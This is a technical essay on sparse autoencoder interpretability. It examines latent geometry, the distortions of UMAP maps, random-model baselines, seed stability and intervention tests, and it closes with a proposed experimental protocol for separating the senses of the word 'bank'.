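*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) measured the cosine between each decoder direction and its nearest neighbour. In SAEs for language models, these cosines were much higher than for random directions, but few were extremely high. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a nearest-neighbour cosine above 0.97, though the ones among these that still fired were not typical latents. In SAEs for the image model Inception-v1, very close neighbours were more common.

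Dalili and Mahdavi examined clusters of more than three similar directions and counted how many principal components it takes to capture 80% of each cluster's variance. The median ratio of latents to components was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral 7B. They take this as a sign that several latents share a small subspace. But directions that were all equally far apart would also give a ratio between 1.25 and 1.5, because the count stops at 80% of the variance. GPT-2's clusters clearly occupy fewer dimensions than such directions would, while Mistral's occupy only slightly fewer.

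A latent can also have a well-placed decoder direction and still be of little use. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that the encoder determines when a latent fires, and that an SAE can learn a suitable decoder direction for a latent that the encoder almost never activates. Li and colleagues partly address this by sizing each point on their map in proportion to how often its latent fires.

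### Clusters from co-occurrence alone

Li and colleagues leave open why latents that fire together should lie near each other. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on a model whose true features are known, because they are words. They represent a passage of Wikipedia text as a list of 10,000 ones and zeros, each recording whether a particular common word appears. The list ignores word order. An autoencoder compresses the list to a much smaller number of dimensions, m, and then rebuilds it.

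This is the reverse of a sparse autoencoder, which expands an activation into a longer list. The compressed list stands for the language model's activation, with more features than dimensions. If word i has direction w_i and its entry in the list is f_i, the autoencoder rebuilds the entry as

$$\hat{f}_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j + b_i\Big)$$

The sum is the interference from other words. Elhage and colleagues treated interference as noise, but Prieto and colleagues show that it can help when words occur together. Suppose "December" and "Christmas" always appeared in the same passages. The autoencoder could give both the same direction, each with a squared length of 0.5. Each word would then receive 0.5 from itself and 0.5 from the other, for the correct total of 1. The two squared lengths would also add up to 1, compared with 2 for separate directions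 of full length.

Sharing directions therefore saves space and keeps the weights small. These benefits matter most when m is small or when training uses weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In the trained autoencoder, "Christmas" on its own gets a value of only 0.2. Other words, such as "December", supply much of the rest. This interference brought the value closer to 1 in 81% of the test passages that contain "Christmas". When all the months appear together, their contributions nearly cancel, so a list of months doesn't produce a false "Christmas". A negative bias and the ReLU suppress many of the remaining false positives.

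With m = 200, a map of the word directions showed clear clusters, such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters weakened at m = 800 but reappeared with weight decay. At m = 1,000, the months formed a circle, like the weekday ring in GPT-2, because neighbouring months appear together more often than distant ones. As m increased further, the directions for the months moved closer to right angles with one another and the circle disappeared, while the Roman numerals stayed in order up to a larger m.

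The clusters also included words that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. At m = 200, the science words separated into medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology, even though the autoencoder could only partly reconstruct many of them. A sensible neighbourhood on a map therefore doesn't guarantee that the model represents the individual words well.

Prieto and colleagues also describe a case in which the arrangement comes from the task rather than from co-occurrence. They trained a network to give the compass direction from one American city to another. Every pair of cities appeared together equally often, yet simple probes on the city vectors recovered the coordinates of cities the probes hadn't been trained on, with an R² (the share of variance a prediction accounts for) of 0.98. When they removed the two directions for the coordinates, the network's accuracy fell from 98% to 22%. When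 they kept only those two, it was still 93%.

In the model of Wikipedia passages, "bank" is one feature with one direction, as in the static vectors that Arora and colleagues studied. If we split it into a finance word and a river word, the two would seldom appear in the same passage, so the autoencoder should move each towards its own topic rather than place them together. Co-occurrence can therefore explain why the finance latent for "bank" lies near "loan", but probably not why it lies near the river latent. A shared word direction could explain that. It plausibly comes from the vector that every "bank" has at the model's input, which the residual stream carries to later layers.

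### Opposite meanings, unrelated directions

In the Gemma Scope SAEs for layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the average cosine between latents for opposite concepts was close to that of randomly chosen pairs. This was true of both encoder and decoder directions across 20 pairs of opposites, though a few pairs had unusually high or low cosines. So antonyms don't consistently point in opposite directions, as they would if "happy" were roughly minus "sad". They don't consistently point in similar directions either, as they might because people often use both words when discussing the same thing. The sample is small and relies on automated descriptions to identify the latents.

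The latents that do point in opposite directions seem mostly unrelated. In layer 10, the most nearly opposite pair has a cosine of −0.99. One latent's description mentions "Great" in titles, and the other's mentions questions about measurements. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes pairs of latents whose encoder weights and decoder directions are both nearly opposite. Since a latent's value cannot be negative, an SAE needs two latents to cover both directions along one line. The pairs in Gemma may be of this kind. If so, their descriptions probably miss what the line represents.

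Adding and subtracting these directions while the model answered "How are you?" had mixed results. With the "sad" direction added, GPT-4o judged 8 of 20 answers to be sadder than normal, and subtracting "happy" as well raised this to 12. With "happy" added, 7 of 20 answers were happier, and subtracting "sad" as well raised this to 11. Subtracting either direction alone usually had no effect. An increase of four answers in 20 could easily be chance, and even a real effect would not require the two directions to be opposite, since each could act on the answer separately.

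### What UMAP keeps

PCA is a poor way to draw a whole dictionary because the variance is spread over too many directions. Li and colleagues found that in layer 12 the variance along the first 100 principal components of the decoder directions falls roughly as a power law with a slope of −0.47. If the power law held exactly, the first component would have about nine times the variance of the hundredth, but the first two would hold only about 8% of the variance in those 100 dimensions. The slopes are shallower in layers 0 and 24 (−0.24 and −0.25), so a two-dimensional plot would capture even less.

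Li and colleagues also estimated how strongly the latents cluster. They say clustering is strongest in the middle layers. But their measure is lowest there, and by their definition a low value means weak clustering, so at least one of these statements must be wrong.

Most of these maps use UMAP, or the similar method t-SNE, instead. As *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* explains, UMAP turns the points into a graph in which each point has weighted links to its nearest neighbours. It then looks for an arrangement in the plane whose own graph resembles the first. If p_ij is the strength of a link in the original space and q_ij its strength on the map, UMAP minimises

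$$\sum_{i<j}\left[p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}} + (1-p_{ij})\log\frac{1-p_{ij}}{1-q_{ij}}\right]$$

The first term pulls neighbours together and the second pushes other points apart. Prieto and colleagues used 15 neighbours per point, which is a common choice. Any latent outside the neighbour lists has a link strength of 0, whether its direction is at right angles or exactly opposite, so a reader cannot tell an opposite latent from an unrelated one on the map.

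UMAP also adjusts the scale around each point, so that a point in a sparse region has links about as strong as one in a crowded region. The size of a cluster on the map is thus a poor guide to how varied its latents are. Distances between points on the map are unreliable for a similar reason. Two directions with a cosine of 0.6 are 0.89 apart, and two at right angles are 1.41 apart, only 1.6 times as far, but on a map the first pair may touch while the second lies at opposite edges.

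A dictionary is particularly hard to show on a flat map because most of its directions are nearly at right angles and thus nearly the same distance apart. At most three points on a plane can all be equally far from one another, so a flat map of thousands of directions has to make some distances much longer than others.

### An elephant made of cells

Biologists use UMAP and t-SNE to map cells by gene activity, and they have tested the distortions in these maps more thoroughly than SAE researchers have. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after flattening. The average Jaccard distance between the two lists was above 0.7, so typically fewer than half of the neighbours were the same. They also ranked cell types by how close they were to one another, and the correlation between the rankings on the map and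 in the original space was at most 0.4.

Distances were distorted even more. Within groups of cells that had been about equally far apart before mapping, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest grew by a factor of 4 to 200. Changing the number of neighbours that UMAP considers could move clusters, merge them or create new ones. Chari and Pachter also trained a network to arrange cells in the outline of an elephant, to show how little the shape of a map means. By their measures, the elephant preserved distances about as well as UMAP and t-SNE did.

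Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but objected that it tests only distances, which UMAP and t-SNE don't try to preserve. They checked instead whether a cell's neighbours on the map belong to the same type. The neighbours matched in over 90% of cases for UMAP and t-SNE, compared with less than 62% for the elephant and for a two-dimensional PCA plot. But every method preserved less than 40% of the exact neighbours. The cell types came from earlier clustering, which might have favoured UMAP, but simulated cells with known types gave the same conclusion.

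The two papers agree that maps distort distances and that quantitative analysis should not rely on them. They disagree about using maps for exploration. Chari and Pachter consider it counterproductive, while Lause and colleagues recommend it, provided that one checks each finding in the original space. The second view seems right for dictionaries too, as long as latents behave like cells in this respect. A latent for "bank" will probably land among latents of the right general kind, but the latent next to it on the map may not be its nearest neighbor in the original space. Telling a word's senses apart depends on such fine differences, so one should check the cosines before drawing a conclusion.

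Large distances and connecting paths on a map can also mislead. In maps of mouse brain cells, *scBubbletree* found that pairs of points the same distance apart on the map could be very different distances apart in 20 dimensions. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* warns that UMAP and t-SNE can suggest trajectories that don't exist. A trail of latents between two clusters for "bank" might therefore look like a series of intermediate meanings when there are none.

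Colouring the map by cluster does not remove the problem. Chari and Pachter point out that common software builds both the clusters and the map from the same neighbour graph, so the two are likely to agree even if the graph is wrong.

### Mapping the descriptions

Some maps arrange latents by their written descriptions instead of their decoder directions. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) present a tool called Concept Explorer and apply it to 36,864 latents from an SAE for SmolLM2, a small language model. They collected the 16 text excerpts that activated each latent most and had GPT5-mini write a short description of what the latent captures. Another model turned each description into a vector, and a layered version of UMAP arranged the vectors on a map. Users start with an overview of selected latents and can zoom in on the other latents that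 each one represents.

Two latents are therefore neighbours on this map if their descriptions are similar. A finance latent and a river latent for "bank" may lie close together if both descriptions include the word, or far apart if one mentions only money and the other only water. The wording of the descriptions affects how close the latents lie, as the weight of the word direction did in the toy model. This kind of map is useful for finding latents on a given subject, but it doesn't show the angles between the latents. Marcílio-Jr and Eler illustrate it with examples and do not measure how well it works.

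To show GPT5-mini which token had activated a latent, the prompt put that token in double angle brackets. Several of the descriptions treat the brackets as part of the text, and one describes a latent as capturing interface commands "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". On the map, a group of latents for "placeholder markers" has the empty brackets as its example. Some of these latents may really respond to such symbols, but part of the group probably comes from the prompt.

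## Testing a picture of senses: random baselines, retraining and intervention

A plot can look like a map of a word's senses even if the model doesn't distinguish them that way, because the plot's shape may come from sparsity and its labels may come from a handful of examples. The three main checks are to repeat the analysis with random weights in the model or the autoencoder, retrain the autoencoder to see whether the same latents reappear, and change the latents to see whether the model's output changes too.

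### Autoencoders for untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared SAEs trained on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters to SAEs trained on three random versions of each model. The first version was the model before any training. The second replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread. The third did the same but kept the trained token vectors at the input and output. As a control, they gave the trained model a fresh random vector each time a token appeared, so a word never had the same input twice.

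To score the latents, Llama 3.1 70B described each one from examples, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in other texts would activate it. In many settings the random versions scored about as well as the trained model, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest models. An accurate description of a latent is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned what it describes.

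The latents did differ between the trained and random models. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while most latents in the random models responded to only one or a few tokens at every layer. Only the trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions.

One latent in layer 12 of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fires on "trainers". Its three strongest examples are about tennis coaches, training equipment and Asics shoes, and their activation values are almost the same (13.13, 13.06 and 13.00). The automatic description mentions people who train others but doesn't mention shoes. A reader who relied on it could think the latent represents one sense of the word rather than the word itself.

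### Which sense findings a random model could reproduce

Heap and colleagues did not test ambiguous words, but their results suggest which of the earlier findings a random model could reproduce. Some of those findings depend only on which token is present. "How" and "how" are different tokens, and so are "s" and a bare apostrophe, and "Monday" with and without a leading space. An SAE for a random model could have a separate latent for each of these tokens. If the latents rarely fired together, PCA would put them at the corners of a triangle, as it does with any mutually exclusive latents.

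A random model could even separate some senses. Its attention still mixes earlier tokens into the activation at "bank", so "bank" gets a different vector after "river" than after "cheque". A latent might pick up this difference without the model having learned anything about rivers or money. One latent would have a harder time responding to "bank" after "river", "stream" and "muddy" alike, because random vectors for these words have nothing in common. Keeping the trained token vectors makes the baseline stricter, because they already capture some of what these words share. This stricter baseline is also the right one for the weekday ring, since static word vectors can already place the months in a circle.

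Random networks may look interpretable because language is sparse. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not the sparse list z, so an SAE can still recover z. Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that random networks may also make their inputs sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more.

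They do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. They cite a study of chess in which SAEs found far more structure in trained models than in random ones, and *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which description scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

### Random latents for a trained model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and made part of the SAE random. They did this in three ways:

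- With a frozen decoder, every decoder direction is random and fixed, and the encoder learns when each latent should fire.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder weights are random, and training adjusts only the decoder and the threshold at which latents fire.

The table shows their results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. The probes use one or five latents to detect properties such as a text's sentiment or language. The editing test swaps latent values to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing its other facts.

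| SAE | Variance explained | Probe on one latent | Probe on five latents | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

In Korznikov and colleagues' significance tests, the trained SAE did better than the random versions in 21 of 30 comparisons on the one-latent probe and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so some of the rest may be real differences too small to detect. Their conclusion that the random versions match trained SAEs is therefore too strong. They also conclude that the usual scores cannot certify that an SAE has found meaningful features.

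The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. By the paper's calculation, the chance that any latent can reach a given feature's direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a latent can have a large component along a feature without pointing exactly along it. If u is the random starting direction and v is a feature at right angles to it, then 0.8u + 0.6v satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. The encoder can learn when v is present, so such a latent could fire on exactly the right sentences.

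The frozen encoder is the most useful baseline for word senses, because random weights largely determine which sentences activate each latent. About 30% of its latents still had description scores above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Gemma's activations already separate many properties of text, so a few of the 73,728 random directions will partly align with any given property.

The larger the dictionary, the higher the best correlation with a word's sense will be by chance, even if no latent has anything to do with the sense. Suppose we correlate 73,728 unrelated latents with the sense labels of some sentences and keep the highest correlation. If the correlations are independent and roughly normal, the highest will be above 0.4 with 100 sentences and about 0.14 with 1,000. Many latents never fire on such small samples, which lowers these figures somewhat, but a correlation of 0.4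 found this way with 100 sentences is still poor evidence that a latent represents the sense.

They also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most frequent features, so a rare sense could lack a latent even in an SAE that reconstructs activations well.

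This test is rather harsh. With 20 of 3,200 features active at once, Garg and colleagues' bound for linear readout is on the order of 20² × ln 3,200, or about 3,200 dimensions, ignoring constants. But crowding can't be the whole explanation, because when all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200.

### Comparing latents with a linear probe

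A linear probe trained on the model's activations gives a comparison from the other side, since it measures how much sense information is available without an SAE. If w is the probe's weight vector, its score on a reconstruction is

$$w\cdot\hat{x} = w\cdot b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i)$$

A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction is also a linear probe on the latent values, with weights w · d_i, where w is the probe's weight vector and d_i is the decoder direction of latent i. A linear probe on all the latents can therefore match any linear probe on the reconstruction. If it does worse than a linear probe on the original activations, and there is enough training data, the SAE must have left some sense information in its reconstruction error.

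He and colleagues' test with 20 ambiguous words fits this pattern. Eight features per sense did worse than the nearest average activation, although most of the gap comes from using so few features. Korznikov and colleagues cite *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a case study in sparse probing, among the evidence that SAEs generalise poorly across tasks. The choice of test matters in such comparisons, because we learn little about whether the SAE helped if every method separates a word's senses perfectly. The scores in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* run from 0.551 to 0.856 on one dataset but from 0.991 to 1.000 on another.

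Latents can be useful even when a probe is more accurate, because an SAE may reveal a use of the word that nobody thought to label. A probe needs labelled sentences and finds only the distinction the labels mark.

### Training the autoencoder again

If a group of latents describes the model, a second SAE trained on the same activations should learn a similar group. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed that sets an SAE's initial weights. When they trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feedforward network in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. The problem appeared in three language models and with several types of SAE. ReLU SAEs were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

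At this rate, an average of 1.5 latents from a group of five for "how" would recur in a second run. If each latent recurred independently, all five would recur only 0.24% of the time. We don't know whether latents for common words are more stable than the rest. Most of the atoms that Arora and colleagues found for static vectors recurred from one random start to another, but there were only 2,000 of them.

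Two SAEs can learn different latents for the same structure. Suppose one SAE covers a circle with four evenly spaced directions, and another uses four directions shifted by 45 degrees. The best match for any latent has a cosine of 0.71, so under a strict test the SAEs would share no latents. With eight directions and a shift of half the spacing, or 22.5 degrees, the best match has a cosine of 0.92. Similarly, one SAE might split the financial uses of "bank" into savings and loans, and another into branches and companies.

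Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to break up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. For a picture of senses, it is better to compare how two SAEs arrange the same sentences than to match their latents one by one. If both separate the river uses of "bank" from the financial ones, the division is stable even though the two SAEs learned different latents.

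### Adding an adjective

A small edit to the text can also change which latents are active. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so they expected the adjective to add latents at the noun without removing those already active. They built 200 sequences, each with a noun and up to five compatible adjectives, and put each phrase into the sentence "This is a …".

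Adding adjectives typically deactivated 20% to 60% of the latents that were active on the plain noun. The share rose with the number of adjectives and often with depth in the model. The main results come from Gemma 3 270M, but larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, showed broadly the same pattern. TopK SAEs cannot meet the original expectation, because every new active latent has to replace another.

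They then applied the same SAE to earlier layers to look for the lost latents. In the middle layers, about 60% had been active earlier. At the noun, around 80% of these had values near zero before the activation function, and few were strongly negative, so most had faded rather than being pushed down by an opposing signal. Because the measure records only whether a latent is active, it counts the loss of a weak latent the same as the loss of a strong one. Weighting each lost latent by its original value would show how much of the noun's representation changed.

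Absorption could explain some of the losses, but SAEs designed to reduce it showed similar trends. Interference could also contribute, since the adjective may shift the values of latents with overlapping directions, but Bolik and colleagues argue that it is unlikely to account for losses this large. Overlap alone is a poor measure of interference. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) defines the average interaction of two latents in a reconstruction as the product of the cosine of their directions, how often they fire together, and the average product of their values when they do. Two latents for "bank" with a cosine of 0.6 therefore have no interaction if they never fire together.

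An added adjective also moves the noun one position later. Repeating the test with a word that barely affects the meaning, as in "This is just a shovel", would show how much of the loss comes from the extra token.

Adding "muddy" to "This is a bank" settles which sense of "bank" is meant, so the finance latents should switch off. But an adjective can also change which latents fire on a noun without changing the noun's sense, and the two effects are hard to tell apart. Suppose 50 latents fire on a noun, and an adjective that leaves its sense unchanged switches off 20 of them and switches on 20 others. The two sets share 30 of 70 latents, a Jaccard similarity of 0.43. If the latents for two different senses of a word also have a similarity of 0.43, the difference between them is no evidence that the SAE separates the senses.

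Bolik and colleagues also compared these sets with human judgements of typicality, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The overlap between the latents for an instance and those for its category was essentially uncorrelated with these judgements. The overlaps did group words into broad categories, though slightly less well than the cosines between the model's own activations.

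### Latents in the right place that never fire

The remaining checks concern causation. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* tests whether a latent with the right decoder direction responds to its feature at all. Its toy model compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. A feature counts as recovered if its absolute cosine similarity with some decoder direction is at least 0.90.

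In a badly trained SAE, the matching latent never fired for 17 of the 22 features, so removing it had no effect. In a well-trained SAE, this happened for only 2. Some of the latents that never fired had an almost perfect cosine similarity with their feature.

One cause is a pair of features that the model stores in opposite directions, v and −v. A latent with direction v matches both if we ignore the sign, but it fires only for the first because latent values cannot be negative. Steering with v can still influence the second, because subtracting v from the activation adds −v. Removing the latent and steering with its direction can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether it matters. Requiring a positive cosine should exclude the match with −v. It would not help with the other cause, found mainly in the badly trained SAE, where TopK selection keeps choosing other latents over a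 suitable one.

The audit of a published SAE for GPT-2 small covered 83 concepts. Only 7 had a close match among the latents, and 1 of those matches was inert. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the share of close matches that are inert runs from about 0.4% to 58%. A few decoder directions were also the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. The latent nearest to "river bank" might also be the nearest to many other concepts, so its closeness to "river bank" should be compared with its closeness to randomly chosen concepts.

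### One latent with many effects

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, asked whether removing the same latent has the same effect everywhere. They used three SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 latents. For every context in which latent j was active, they measured the change

$$\Delta_j = \text{logits}(\hat{x} - f_j d_j) - \text{logits}(\hat{x})$$

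Here "logits" stands for the rest of the model, from layer 12 to the next-token scores. They compared the result with the intact reconstruction instead of the original activation so that the SAE's reconstruction error wouldn't count as part of the latent's effect.

A latent's changes to the output rarely all lay along one line, as they would if it always pushed the output the same way. The changes for latents tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, more often lay in a space of a few dimensions. Latents involved in copying or following a rule given in the prompt mostly had scattered effects, as we would expect if the word to be copied differs each time.

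Part of this contrast may come from how the latents were chosen. The factual ones were selected by an intervention, which favours latents that affect the output in an organised way, while the others were selected from latents active just before a correct answer. The groups also differ greatly in size. For one SAE, the factual task gave 12,900 latents and the simplest copying task gave 5.

A latent can represent a single sense even if changing it affects the scores of different next words in different sentences. In "she opened an account at the bank", the financial sense might make "and" or "yesterday" more likely next, while in "the bank raised its" it favours "rates". To detect the latent's role, we have to measure the scores of continuations that depend on the sense.

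### Why a matching latent may not matter

Write L for the score of a financial continuation minus the score of a river one, and g for the gradient of L with respect to the activation at "bank". If the latent's contribution is small, removing latent i changes L by approximately

$$\Delta L \approx -f_i\,(g\cdot d_i)$$

Removing a latent can leave L unchanged even if its value f_i follows the sense perfectly, positive on every financial use and zero on every other. This happens if the decoder direction d_i is at right angles to g. The latent's correlation with the sense depends only on f_i, while the effect of removing it also depends on what later layers do with d_i.

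This could happen in several ways. Later tokens can attend directly to "cheque", so the model may not need the sense recorded at "bank". The latent might respond to the financial topic and affect which names or numbers come next, without affecting the reading of "bank". Or a second latent may carry the same information and make up for the loss of the first. Removing either one would then have little effect even though removing both would change the reading, so an intervention should include all the latents that carry the information.

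The calendar interventions passed this kind of test, because moving the activation within the weekday plane changed the model's answer. No one has run a comparable test on any of the plots of "how".

### Five clusters by chance

Researchers also have to account for how many pictures they looked at before choosing one. Engels and colleagues inspected roughly 500 clusters for GPT-2 small. Suppose we test 500 clusters for a link with word sense. If none has such a link and each has a 1% chance of passing anyway, we should expect 500 × 0.01 = 5 to pass, which is enough examples for a figure in a paper. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%.

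Choosing the components afterwards makes this worse. The first three components form three possible pairs, so there are 1,500 plots to test, and about 15 would pass. The weekday ring is less open to this problem than a plot of "how", because only the weekdays had an order, known in advance, to compare the plot against.

The simplest remedy is to test the chosen clusters on new sentences. If five clusters passed by chance, we expect only 0.05 of them, on average, to pass a second test at the 1% level. Alternatively, we can use a stricter threshold for all 500 tests. A threshold of 0.0001 keeps the overall chance of a false positive at about 5%, but a p-value that low requires at least 9,999 random shuffles of the labels.

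*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) selects latents using knockoffs, a method that limits the expected share of false positives among those selected. It gives each latent an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other latents but no further link to the labels. A classifier receives both, and a latent counts as evidence of a real link only if the classifier relies on it more than on its copy. The number of cases in which the classifier relies more on the copy gives an estimate of how many false positives to expect.

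From the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia 70M, the method selected 129 as related to the sentiment of film reviews, with a target of at most 10% false positives, or about 13 latents. The guarantee relies on treating latent values as normally distributed, which is doubtful when many latents are usually zero. Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% carry no relevant signal, but this doesn't follow, because a latent can miss the threshold when there are too few sentences or when another latent carries the same information.

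### A protocol for "bank"

A test of the latents for "bank" could combine these checks. The main difficulty is that financial uses tend to occur in financial texts, so a latent for the topic can pass for a latent for the sense. Crossing the two separates them:

| Sentence up to "bank" | Finance topic latent | Finance sense latent | Word latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| After signing the mortgage, he queued at the bank | on | on | on |
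| Still carrying his fishing rod, he queued at the bank | off | on | on |
| After signing the mortgage, he camped on the bank | on | off | on |
| Still carrying his fishing rod, he camped on the bank | off | off | on |

As with "how", the text that settles the sense has to come before the word. The protocol would then run as follows:

1. Write 100 sentences of each kind, using many different verbs and topics. Keep "bank" in lower case with a leading space, and match its position in the sentence across the four kinds. Set aside half of each kind for the final test, and keep sentences with similar wording in the same half.
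2. Use only the first half to find the group of latents, choose the components to plot and train a simple classifier for the sense. Add sentences with "loan" and "stream" but without "bank", to see which latents respond to the topic in general.
3. Apply the classifier to the 200 sentences in the second half. Guessing gives 50%, with a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a score of 57% would be barely distinguishable from chance.
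4. Run the same procedure on a random model that keeps its trained token vectors and on an SAE with a frozen encoder. Train a linear probe on the original activations for comparison.
5. Shuffle the sense labels within each topic and repeat everything from the search onwards. Shuffling only at the end would leave out the advantage gained by choosing the best group.
6. Train SAEs with five seeds at each of three widths. For all 15, report the accuracy and whether the distances between the test sentences stay similar.

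The last step is the intervention. Take pairs such as "he queued at the bank" and "he camped on the bank", and add the same words after each, such as "and looked at the". Let L be the average score of financial continuations such as "cashier" and "clerk", minus that of river continuations such as "water" and "reeds". ("Current" would be a bad choice, because it fits both a river and an account.) Starting from the reconstruction at "bank" in the first sentence, replace the values of the chosen latents G with those from the second, f′:

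$$\hat{x}_G = \hat{x} + \sum_{i\in G}(f'_i - f_i)\,d_i$$

Replacing the whole reconstruction at "bank" with the one from the second sentence shows how much any change at that word can affect L. Suppose L is 3.0 at first, −2.5 after the full replacement and −1.0 after replacing only the chosen latents. The chosen latents then account for (3.0 + 1.0)/(3.0 + 2.5), or 73%, of the possible effect. Changing randomly chosen latents by the same total amount should change L much less, and continuations that fit both senses should keep roughly the same scores.

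All four kinds of sentence need this test. If replacing the group changes L only when the topic also changes, the latents probably represent the topic. If the full replacement hardly changes L, the model must be getting the sense from earlier words such as "queued", and the experiment can't show whether the latents at "bank" matter. Measuring the word immediately after "bank", or also changing the activations at the earlier words, fixes this.
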